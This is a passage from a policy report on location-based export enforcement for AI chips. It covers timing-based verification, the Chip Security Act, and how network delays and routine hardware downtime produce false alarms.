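# False alarms, silent chips and alert triage in location-based export enforcement

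## What a location alert is and who would act on it

Location-based export enforcement means checking whether a controlled product, once exported, is still somewhere its authorization allows. The United States does not yet do this systematically for AI chips. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls, has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would make the Commerce Department require some form of checking after export.

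The chips are the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The Commerce Department's control list covers the chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. For example, it is diversion if a firm in Malaysia lawfully buys a server containing these chips and then ships it to Shenzhen. It is also diversion if the server stays in Malaysia but goes to a customer whom the authorization excludes, though measuring the server's location will not detect this.

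A location alert is a notice that a check on a chip got a reply too slow to settle where the chip is, a reply that contradicted the records, or no reply. Both smuggled and lawful chips produce such alerts.

### How BIS loses sight of a chip

Chip designers often do not sell to the company that will use the chip. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, described a chain of sales in which the chip goes to a server maker, then a distributor, then a reseller, and finally the company that will run it. Each handover gives smugglers a chance. Factories abroad make most of these chips, so US officers have few chances to step in.

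After the first sale, BIS works from indirect evidence. Feldgoise lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own confessions, and end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared and are being used as declared. These methods do catch people, and indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but they depend on somebody noticing something wrong. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export.

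Smugglers exploit this gap. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace three likely pathways, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia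 chips are reaching China illegally (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

BIS can also tighten the rules for whole countries. In November 2026 it began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. A reseller with a hub in Malaysia complained that customers who had already passed screening now face another layer of compliance (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A location check is narrower because it applies to one chip at a time.

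### One check, step by step

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, gives the fullest public description of a location check. Their design needs landmark servers, trusted servers at known places that time how long a chip takes to reply. A chip registry, which records each chip's serial number, owner and expected location, makes the design much stronger.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a request that nobody could have predicted, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
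2. The chip signs the request with a secret key stored inside it. The signature is the chip's attestation, a cryptographic proof of its identity, and it stops an ordinary computer from answering in the chip's place.
3. The server measures how long the signed reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between chip and server.
4. Whoever runs the system compares that distance with the borders of prohibited countries and with the chip's entry in the registry.

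In the third step, a quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, since the chip may be far away or the network may be slow. In the paper's worked example, a chip in Tokyo replies to a server in Osaka fast enough to make China implausible. A second chip, which its Japanese buyer has resold to a company in Shanghai, replies too slowly to exclude China. The slow reply does not show that the chip is in China, but Brass and Aarne conclude that the case deserves further investigation.

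The location checks use timing rather than satellite positioning because GPS signals are easy to fake (one demonstration cost about $200) and often do not get through data-center walls. Timing is less precise, however. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's figure of about 20 miles at best, which is far too coarse to tell one building in a city from another.

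A location check has four possible outcomes, and all but the first raise an alert. The location is confirmed if the reply comes fast enough to exclude every prohibited place and agrees with the registry. It is unconfirmed if the reply is valid but too slow to rule out a prohibited location. The reply contradicts the registry if it shows that the chip cannot be where it is registered, as when a chip registered in Frankfurt answers a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. The chip is silent if it gives no valid reply by the deadline. A silent chip may be broken, unplugged, still in its crate, behind a new firewall, or held by someone who is hiding it.

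Of the three kinds of alert, a contradiction is the most informative, but a smuggler can sometimes avoid it. The chip's new owner can disconnect it from the network, which makes it silent, or let it answer only distant servers, which leaves it unconfirmed. A lawful chip could give either result. Repeated checks help a little. Brass and Aarne suggest watching for chips that stop reporting or whose usual reply time suddenly changes, though they note that a data center's new network connection could have the same effect as a move.

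### False alarms and missed diversions

Whether an alert is right depends on what has happened to the chip, which the person reading the alert does not know.

| | Chip has been diverted | Chip has not been diverted |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Missed diversion | Correct pass |

An accurate location check can still produce a false alarm. Suppose an owner moves servers from one approved country to another, with permission, and nobody updates the registry. The next check correctly finds the chips away from their registered location and triggers an alert, which is a false alarm because no diversion took place.

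The system can miss a diversion when a sophisticated smuggler uses a private fiber line, which has less delay than the public internet, to make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. It can also miss one when the chip stays in place and only its user changes. The system's settings also affect which cell of the table a case falls into. A stricter time limit makes it harder for diverted chips to pass but flags more lawful chips on slow connections.

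Brass and Aarne use "false negative" for the result when a lawful chip close to a landmark server answers too slowly to verify. Their test checks for proof that a chip is in a permitted location, and in this case it wrongly fails to find any. For an investigator, the same event is a false alarm, or false positive, because it is an alert about an innocent chip. Brass and Aarne's term can therefore mislead readers into thinking of smuggled chips that escape detection.

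### Who would see the alert first

Nobody has settled who would act on a location alert. Brass and Aarne leave open whether chipmakers or an agency such as BIS should run the checks, and the choice matters because the alert's possible recipients know very different things.

The chipmaker can tell whether a reply is genuine, since it designed the security hardware and can vouch for the keys. It knows who first bought the chip but may know nothing about later buyers. The exporter, often a server maker or distributor, holds the license, the shipping papers and the name of the declared end user. It can also telephone the customer, though it would much prefer an innocent explanation.

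The data-center owner is best placed to explain an alert, because its staff would know if a hall had lost power or a technician had sent a board back for repair. But if the chip has been diverted, the owner is also the party most likely to lie. BIS can compare an alert with license histories, intelligence and the results of earlier visits, and it can notice that three unrelated exporters sold to the same reseller, which has since disappeared. But it knows very little about the daily running of a particular data center, so it can't tell a chip awaiting repair from one in a smuggler's warehouse.

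*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the most recent full text of the bill in Congress, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require anyone in the supply chain, from designer to distributor, to provide this information. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, could also require companies to report failed confirmations to BIS after they have had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Companies would then see every alert first, and BIS would receive only those that remained after these checks and repairs.

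After an alert, someone has to find out what happened. Feldgoise describes location checks as a source of leads, and CSET considers physical inspection a useful supplement to them, especially for follow-up. An unexplained alert would therefore tend to lead to an inspection, though Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It allowed 180 days for implementation. In July 2025, industry associations objected to its "burdensome" requirements and asked for a review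 of technical feasibility first.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presented the measure as a way to keep exported chips out of the hands of the Chinese military. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required mechanisms that reliably verify whether a chip has gone astray "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's amendment of June 28 instead requires them to the extent consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department itself will have sent to Congress. This gives the department much more say over how demanding the system is.

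By December the bill was close to being included in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's December 3 report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time. Faisal wrote a day later that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, that the chairman's approval was the last one needed, and that the text of the package was due within days. Until it is released, the June amendment is the best guide to the wording, though details may change.

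The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the Act, argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly and drive buyers to Chinese alternatives, or approve more exports and accept large-scale diversion. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that advancing the Act through the defense bill is hindering debate on an untried form of control.

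The June text covers chips and computers for data centers and leaves out central processors and most network switches. It permits four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories on site, at the end user's approved destination;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for (here "attestation" means a company's statement, and has nothing to do with a chip's signature);
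- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server, the method set out above;
- anything else that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

Commerce may vary the mechanism by region and by company, and its choice will largely determine the number of alerts. Ping-based checks can test every connected chip every day, while an audit produces a few findings a year and a company's statement covers its whole stock at once. CSET compared five families of methods and judged that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly notes that the text calls the audits "periodic" but does not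 require them to be unannounced, so an owner could remove incriminating evidence before the inspectors came.

Under the June text of the Act, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The text does not forbid kill switches, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. In practice, a system built on this text would leave a suspicious chip running. Brass and Aarne had imagined regulators disabling or slowing chips that fail to verify. Without that power, an alert has consequences only if a person follows it up.

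The bill's timetable is slow, giving Commerce 210 days after enactment to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue the final rule. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, mandatory checks need not begin before December 2027. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, with notice to Congress, after finding, among other things, that they unduly burden US competitiveness.

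### Nvidia's software and the dispute over feasibility

In December 2025, APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips* relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had developed software that let customers see which country a chip was in, starting with its Blackwell generation. The location feature was optional and came as part of a package for monitoring the health of large GPU fleets. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is free. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

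On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. They would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue to visit customer sites after shipment. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, but these belong to customers who adopted it voluntarily, which a smuggler would not do. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and its passage on the tool does not say how often checks fail.

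The announcement bears on an earlier dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts whom Reuters consulted agreed. In November 2026 he said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea of chip tracking in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did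 not respond to requests for comment. Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid license before it could connect at all.

Foster has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether chips can answer such checks. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Cost is also unlikely to be an obstacle. Brass and Aarne estimate that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million for several years and need a few dozen servers at most. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

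The objection that location checks are "untested" is harder to dismiss, because no one has published how many lawful chips would fail a mandatory check in an ordinary month, across hundreds of data centers with uneven networks and owners who did not ask for it. A demonstration on cooperative chips shows that the method can work, and a fleet of willing customers shows that it can run at some scale, but BIS can't get that number from either.

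## Network delay and chips that fail the distance test

The missing number depends largely on the internet path between the chip and the landmark server. Most causes of slow replies are unrelated to smuggling. Researchers have measured their effect on hundreds of machines other than AI chips, and the results give a rough idea of what to expect for AI chips.

### From delay to distance

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in fiber-optic cable. If a chip's reply takes T milliseconds to reach the server, the chip can be at most D kilometers away, where

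D = 200 × T.

In practice the server measures the round-trip time and halves it, so every millisecond measured adds 100 km to D. Halving is safe even when the outward and return routes differ, since the signal must still cover the distance between server and chip twice.

D is only the chip's maximum distance from the server. The chip may be anywhere inside a circle of that radius, so it passes only if the circle contains no prohibited territory. Alpay and Alpay (2026) therefore call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*.

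Brass and Aarne based their Tokyo and Shanghai example on average ping times between real data centers. The reply from Tokyo took 4.665 ms one way to reach Osaka, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. The reply from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the circle of possible locations is far bigger than it needs to be. It covers most of China but also all of Japan, including the Tokyo address where the chip was supposed to be.

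The Tokyo chip passes by very little. The nearest corner of China, where its border meets those of Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km from Osaka in a straight line, less than 30 km outside the circle. (Part of North Korea is inside it. Brass and Aarne set that aside because the country is so badly connected that a chip there could hardly answer Osaka in under 5 ms.)

Now suppose the Tokyo data center's internet provider sends its traffic to Osaka through a distant exchange, which adds 1,000 km of cable in each direction. The one-way delay rises by 5 ms to 9.665 ms, and D rises to 1,933 km. Beijing and Shanghai are now inside the circle, so the check raises an alert about a chip that has not moved. A detour of 30 km each way would have been enough to bring that northeastern corner inside the circle.

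The choice of speed limit also matters. A smuggler with a radio or satellite link might beat the speed of light in fiber, so Brass and Aarne consider a second limit, the speed of light in a vacuum, which nobody can beat. This increases the radius of every circle by half. The Tokyo chip's radius becomes 1,400 km, and the chip fails even without a detour. Brass and Aarne thought that lawful chips might fail under this limit "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases", based on "a moderate amount of experimentation" with ping times to landmarks. That is a good reason to avoid the strictest limit, but they give no sample size or list of routes, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

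### Where the extra delay comes from

Internet traffic follows agreements between network companies, so it often doesn't take the shortest path. Brass and Aarne describe a packet from Moscow to New York that travels through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. They also found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A round trip of 356 ms gives a radius of 35,600 km, but no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the result can't rule out any location. According to an undated implementation outline from IAPS, providers in countries with less developed networks may send even domestic traffic through other countries.

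Network congestion delays packets because they have to wait when equipment along the route is busy. This delay comes and goes, so a chip that fails the distance test at noon can pass it at midnight.

**Private backbones.** Large cloud companies carry traffic over their own networks, which can add delay before it reaches the public internet. The IAPS outline therefore recommends placing landmark servers in data centers that connect directly to internet providers, ideally the ones that chip owners use. A 2024 forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, reports that Amazon's cloud responded several times faster than Microsoft's from the author's home in British Columbia, and that Microsoft's delays gave a radius that stretched across the Pacific. Between Microsoft's two South Korean regions, in Seoul and Busan, the median round trip over 30 days was 10 ms. That gives a radius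 of 1,000 km for two sites about 325 km apart, and a circle of that size around Seoul reaches well into China.

Data center firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside. If a firewall allows the check only through a company gateway in another city, the measured delay includes the journey to that city and back. Alpay and Alpay had a related problem with a rented Nvidia B200 that did not answer ordinary pings, so they had to time a connection to an open port instead.

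The chip needs time to sign its answer. This probably takes under 1 ms, according to the forum post, but a full millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. The IAPS outline notes that most AI chips can't run the exchange alone, so a central processor in the same server has to relay the messages.

If a data center changes internet providers and the new route is 400 km longer each way, the one-way delay jumps by 2 ms, as if the chips had moved 400 km farther from the server.

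The forum post proposes a way to cancel out most of these effects. The server first sends an ordinary ping to the internet address where the chip is supposed to be, then a request that the chip must sign, and subtracts the first response time from the second. Congestion and detours affect both messages, so the subtraction removes most of their effect and leaves the signing time plus any travel time between the address and the chip. This would catch a smuggler who leaves a computer in Tokyo to pass messages on to Shanghai. But if the smuggler takes the computer to Shanghai too, both messages go there and the difference stays small. The method tests whether a chip is near its internet address, so BIS would still need to know where the address is.

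### How often honest machines fail

The United States test in *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to providing the figure BIS needs. The paper presents a system for checking where the computers in a blockchain network are. Each landmark first pings other machines at known locations and records the greatest distance it sees for each delay. The resulting curve reflects how the local internet behaves and replaces the 200-km formula. Several landmarks then time the target machine, and the system calculates how far the machine could be from the place its owner claims.

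The researchers tested 450 machines that really were in the United States, and 206 in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba for which they made false claims of a US location. None of the false claims could be pinned down to within 1,000 km of the claimed location. A cutoff of 1,000 km therefore caught all of them, but it also rejected some honest machines:

| Landmark servers | Honest machines located to within 100 km | Honest machines wrongly rejected at 1,000 km |
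|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 20% |
| 37 | 25% | 15% |
| 450 | 45% | 5% |

With 450 landmarks, raising the cutoff to 1,500 km brought wrongful rejections down to 2%, but one false claim in ten then got through.

The learned curve accounts for much of this performance. When Sheng and colleagues used the plain speed of light in fiber with the same 450 landmarks, only 67% of honest machines came within 1,000 km, so about a third would have failed. An older method that fits a straight line to the delays managed about 85%. But the curve assumes that no connection is much faster than those the landmarks have already measured, and a smuggler with a private fiber line could break that assumption. Brass and Aarne's formula produces more false alarms but is harder to fool. A regulator would have to weigh false alarms against missed smuggling, and might reasonably use the curve for ordinary customers and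 the formula for risky ones.

These rates do not transfer directly to chips. The test machines were volunteer-hosted measurement probes, often on connections worse than a data center's. But the United States has excellent networks, and many exported chips go to places with worse ones. Sheng and colleagues timed ordinary pings because the probes couldn't run their software, so the rates leave out any delay from signing.

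*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) locates computers without trusted landmarks by having them measure the network delays between one another. Its software compares these delays with those expected from each possible location and picks the best fit. On 943 European machines in Nym, an anonymity network, the median error was 60 km, but the average was 178 km because a minority of machines had very large errors. The software also gives each machine a confidence score, which is the share of its measurements that fall within plausible speeds. A third of the machines scored below the chosen threshold, and their median error was 256 km, against 55 km for the rest. Some of these low scores may not be false alarms, because the machines' owners may have given the wrong town.

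For export enforcement, the more useful result comes from Kohls and Diaz's simulation of 15 European countries, in which the system picked the right country 92% of the time. The remaining 8% would be a nuisance, because a system that reports best-fit locations could place a lawful chip in the wrong country, whereas a distance circle errs only by being too large. A location check would class that error as a contradiction rather than an unconfirmed result, and investigators would take it more seriously.

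The direction of the landmarks matters as well as their number. Spain is at the corner of Europe, so most of the landmarks that timed a Spanish machine were on the same side of it, with few on the other sides to offset the error from a slow route. Kohls and Diaz linked 95% of failed checks in Spain to this problem, but only about 20% in Romania, which has neighbors all around it.

Two other designs make different assumptions about the machine's owner. CPV, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015), checks a machine against a triangle of landmarks and can allow for routes that are slower in one direction than the other. Sheng and colleagues point out that it assumes the owner cannot slow down replies on purpose, which a smuggler can easily do. Weinberg and colleagues (2018) studied proxies, servers that relay other people's traffic, whose operators may misstate which country the servers are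 in. Their method allows for the delay that a relay adds, so it is relevant to chips behind a company gateway. But according to Sheng and colleagues, it cannot guarantee a maximum distance between a machine and its claimed location if the owner is cheating.

Even with 450 landmarks, the US test located fewer than half of the honest machines to within about 100 km. The IAPS outline is therefore too generous in citing both VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc as evidence of that accuracy.

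### Tests on AI chips

Alpay and Alpay's 2026 tests are the most detailed published ones on AI hardware. They rented GPUs from cloud companies and timed connections to the machines from public measurement points around the world. For the B200, 169 points responded. The researchers discarded one that gave an impossibly fast time, evidently because its recorded location was wrong. The rest placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center. For an older V100, 167 points placed the machine within 270 km. The results differed because of the nearest useful measurement point in each test, which showed that the B200 was within 79 km of it but could only show that the V100 was within 298 km.

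A run on a rented machine in Sofia went much less well. Only 30 of 48 landmarks obtained a reply time, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The researchers also tested 11 false locations. The timing ruled out nine, including Sydney and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik, so they had to use other information about the network to settle the matter.

These tests show that a GPU in an ordinary data center can be as easy to locate as any other computer when good landmarks are close by. They don't give a false-alarm rate, because they covered only a handful of machines and timed the server's network connection rather than a signed reply from the chip.

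There is even less evidence from the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate timing checks as highly effective, but they describe the H100 demonstration as rudimentary and give no error rates. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, Nvidia's software is about as accurate as other internet-based services. Little can be inferred from that comparison about how many lawful chips would fail, because Alpay and Alpay's accuracy ranged from 44 km to more than 3,000 km with one general method.

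Estimates of how many landmarks the world needs range from a few dozen to 500, and they differ for a similar reason. Sheng and colleagues used 450 for the United States alone and still rejected one in 20 machines whose claimed location was true. But they were trying to confirm a claimed location, while Brass and Aarne only want to exclude a few countries. For that purpose, Australia and South America may need only a few landmarks each, because they are far from China and Russia. Brass and Aarne expect to need one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe.

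### What repeated pings can fix

A landmark server does not rely on a single ping. Sheng and colleagues sent 20 and kept the fastest, and Kohls and Diaz sent 200. The fastest reply is the best one because the network can add delay but can never make a signal outrun light. Each round trip R, in milliseconds, has three parts:

R = d/100 + r + q,

where d is the true distance in kilometers, r is the fixed delay from an indirect route and from signing, and q is the time spent waiting in traffic. Only q changes from one ping to the next. With enough pings, at least one will probably meet almost no traffic, and its q will be close to zero.

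Suppose one ping in ten gets through without delay. The chance that all 20 pings are delayed is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 200 pings, it is practically zero. This assumes the pings are independent, but pings sent within the same few seconds all meet the same congestion. The IAPS outline therefore recommends repeating the measurement over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. If each session has a 12% chance of failing because of congestion, three sessions on different days would all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

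Repeating the test does not remove the delay caused by an indirect route. The Tokyo chip with the 1,000-km detour has an extra 10 ms in every round trip, so its fastest reply will still be too slow after a month of testing. Sheng and colleagues rejected 5% of honest machines even though they used the fastest of 20 pings. They blame poor connections between those machines and neighboring internet providers, so more pings would probably not have prevented many of the rejections.

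Failures caused by bad network routes recur at the same sites. If 5% of chips fail on Monday, most of the same chips will fail on Tuesday, and all the chips in a badly connected data center will fail together. A chip diverted to Shanghai would also fail every day, so a rule that flags only persistent failures would filter out temporary congestion but still flag lawful chips on bad routes along with diverted ones.

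If an agency excuses a site after confirming once that its slow replies have an innocent cause, the site becomes a good place to steal chips from. Those chips already fail every check, so moving one to China later would produce no new signal unless its reply time also changed.

It is better to shorten the route by using a landmark server on the data center's own network, which can avoid the detour. Sheng and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of extra landmarks to the greater variety of internet providers. Where a shorter route isn't possible, the IAPS outline suggests tracing the packets' path and asking the internet provider about it. If traffic from a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo passes through a distant exchange, that could innocently explain the delay, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Tokyo.

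### Sites near a restricted border

Adding landmark servers helps less the closer a data center is to a prohibited country. If a chip is b kilometers from the border, the nearest point on that border is at most b kilometers farther from any server than the chip is. To rule out that point, at least one server must receive a reply with extra delay equivalent to less than b kilometers, or b/100 milliseconds round trip, regardless of how many servers there are or where they are.

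| Site of the chip | Prohibited territory | Approximate distance | Extra round-trip delay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | North Korea | 38 km | 0.38 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad (Russia) | 100 km | 1 ms |
| Seoul | China | 390 km | 3.9 ms |
| Tokyo | China | 1,080 km | 10.8 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | China (Hainan) | 1,900 km | 19 ms |

The two distances from Seoul come from the forum post. The distance from Gdansk comes from Brass and Aarne, who measure it to the city of Kaliningrad. The other two are straight-line distances. All the limits use the speed of light in fiber and assume the best possible landmark, so real limits would be tighter.

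Kuala Lumpur's delay allowance is generous, so a lawful chip there could have a fairly poor connection and still pass if a landmark server is nearby. Malaysia is one of the countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. In Seoul, however, a signing time of 1 ms would by itself be more than twice the delay allowed for excluding North Korea. If signing always takes the same time, the system can subtract it, as Kohls and Diaz suggest for a similar calculation, but any variation in signing time would still matter.

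For South Korea, a regulator could decide that China is the real concern and judge North Korea by other evidence, as Brass and Aarne do. That raises the allowance tenfold. It doesn't help in Gdansk, where the nearby territory belongs to Russia and has ordinary internet connections, so a slow reply from a lawful chip could look the same as one from a chip across the border.

The IAPS outline recommends especially dense landmarks around the borders between North and South Korea and between Taiwan and China. It also suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, which would require owners to install antennas. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve video and on-site inspections for high-risk exports and for cases where timing checks give odd results. Such results would be common at the few sites closest to a border, so it may be cheaper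 to schedule inspections there from the start than to investigate each slow reply.

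## Ordinary data-center work that makes chips look moved or missing

A chip that is switched off can't answer a landmark server. Lawful chips spend some time without power, in crates or in transit between countries, and a location system that doesn't account for this will raise alerts about them. The number of alerts depends on how long each absence lasts relative to the reply deadline, so repair times matter as much as failure rates.

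### One server from shipment to scrap

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells a server with eight controlled chips to a data center near Kuala Lumpur, with a valid license. The chips have no power or network connection during the journey, so timing checks can't detect a diversion then, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. If the deadline for a first response ran from the day of export, the checks could also raise eight false alarms before the server was unpacked. The registry needs an entry such as "shipped, not yet installed", with a date by which the chips should first respond.

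The server may then wait in a warehouse until the data center has a finished hall and enough electricity. Government approvals can also delay installation. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026. Washington had opened a route for licensed sales to China, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. A chip in that stockpile would be silent for as long as the two governments disagreed.

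Chips first reply when technicians connect the server, which may happen before it reaches the country listed in the registry. If the server maker tests the finished rack in Taiwan before delivery, for example, the chips could reply from there while the registry lists them in Malaysia. New hardware also breaks often. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a training cluster built from accelerators new to service, gives an availability of 86.3% in the first month and 98.3% in the last, so about one accelerator in seven was out of use at any time during the first month.

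When a chip fails in a Kuala Lumpur data center, technicians replace it. The old chip goes silent, and the new one responds to location checks from a site where the registry doesn't list it, so one repair can cause two alerts. A third follows if the old chip responds from the maker's repair center abroad while engineers test it. The maker may send the repaired chip to a different customer, in which case its serial number never returns to Kuala Lumpur.

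Owners also keep spare servers. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean training cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 servers, three of which (about 5%) were spares. A spare that stays switched on responds to checks like any other server, but one stored on a shelf can't respond until it is installed to replace a broken server.

If the owner moves the server to another approved country, its chips go silent in transit. After it arrives, their location won't match the registry if nobody has updated the entry. If the owner sells the server without moving it, there is no alert, even though the registry now lists the wrong owner. When the server goes to a recycler at the end of its life, its chips go silent permanently.

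Enforcement can also make chips go silent. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick chips at random and have their owners send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Every chip on its way there would fail a location check.

### How often chips break and how long repairs take

The figure most often quoted for permanent failures comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, followed its 448 A100 chips for 895 days and its 608 H100 chips for 146 days. Operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, and the counts bear it out:

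- A100: 448 × 895 / 365 = 1,099 chip-years
- H100: 608 × 146 / 365 = 243 chip-years
- Rate: 6 / 1,342 = 0.45% a year

Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%. The rate for the H100s alone is 0.8%. The count also leaves out the testing period before Delta opened, when errors were about ten times as frequent. Delta's chips were busy only about half the time, so a commercial fleet that uses its chips more heavily may well lose more of them.

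Broader definitions of failure give much higher rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing vendor repairs. IBM's figure probably includes any broken part of a server, while Delta's includes only replaced GPUs. The broader count may be more useful for location checks, because a server waiting for a new power supply can't respond, just like one waiting for a new GPU.

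Most repairs are short. Delta's operators took an average of 0.88 hours to return an A100 server to service and 2.2 hours for an H100 server. From this, Cui and colleagues estimate that the A100 servers were available 99.4% of the time and the H100 servers 99.3%. The remaining 0.6% or 0.7% probably overstates how long chips were unable to answer a location check. The estimate assumes that every critical error takes a server out of service, and it includes time spent "draining", when a server finishes its current jobs and accepts no new ones before a reboot. The healthy chips in a draining server can still answer a location check.

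Some recoveries take far longer than average. One H100 server was back two minutes after its reboot began, while an A100 server took 23 hours from the start of draining to the end of the reboot. In an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), the whole process could take up to 48 hours. Operators may then test the machine before using it again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a fleet of thousands of GPUs, describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours for every repaired or newly added server. The chips have power during that test, but they can reach a landmark server only if the operator's network setup allows it.

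Repairs take longest when they depend on another company. In the *SIGMA* cluster, automation cut the average time to return a server to use from 55.5 hours to about 5, but this calculation assumes replacement hardware is immediately available. In practice, repair time depended mainly on the outside repair company's schedule. A chip sent abroad for repair could easily be away for weeks, though none of these studies measures that.

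### Interrupted jobs and silent chips

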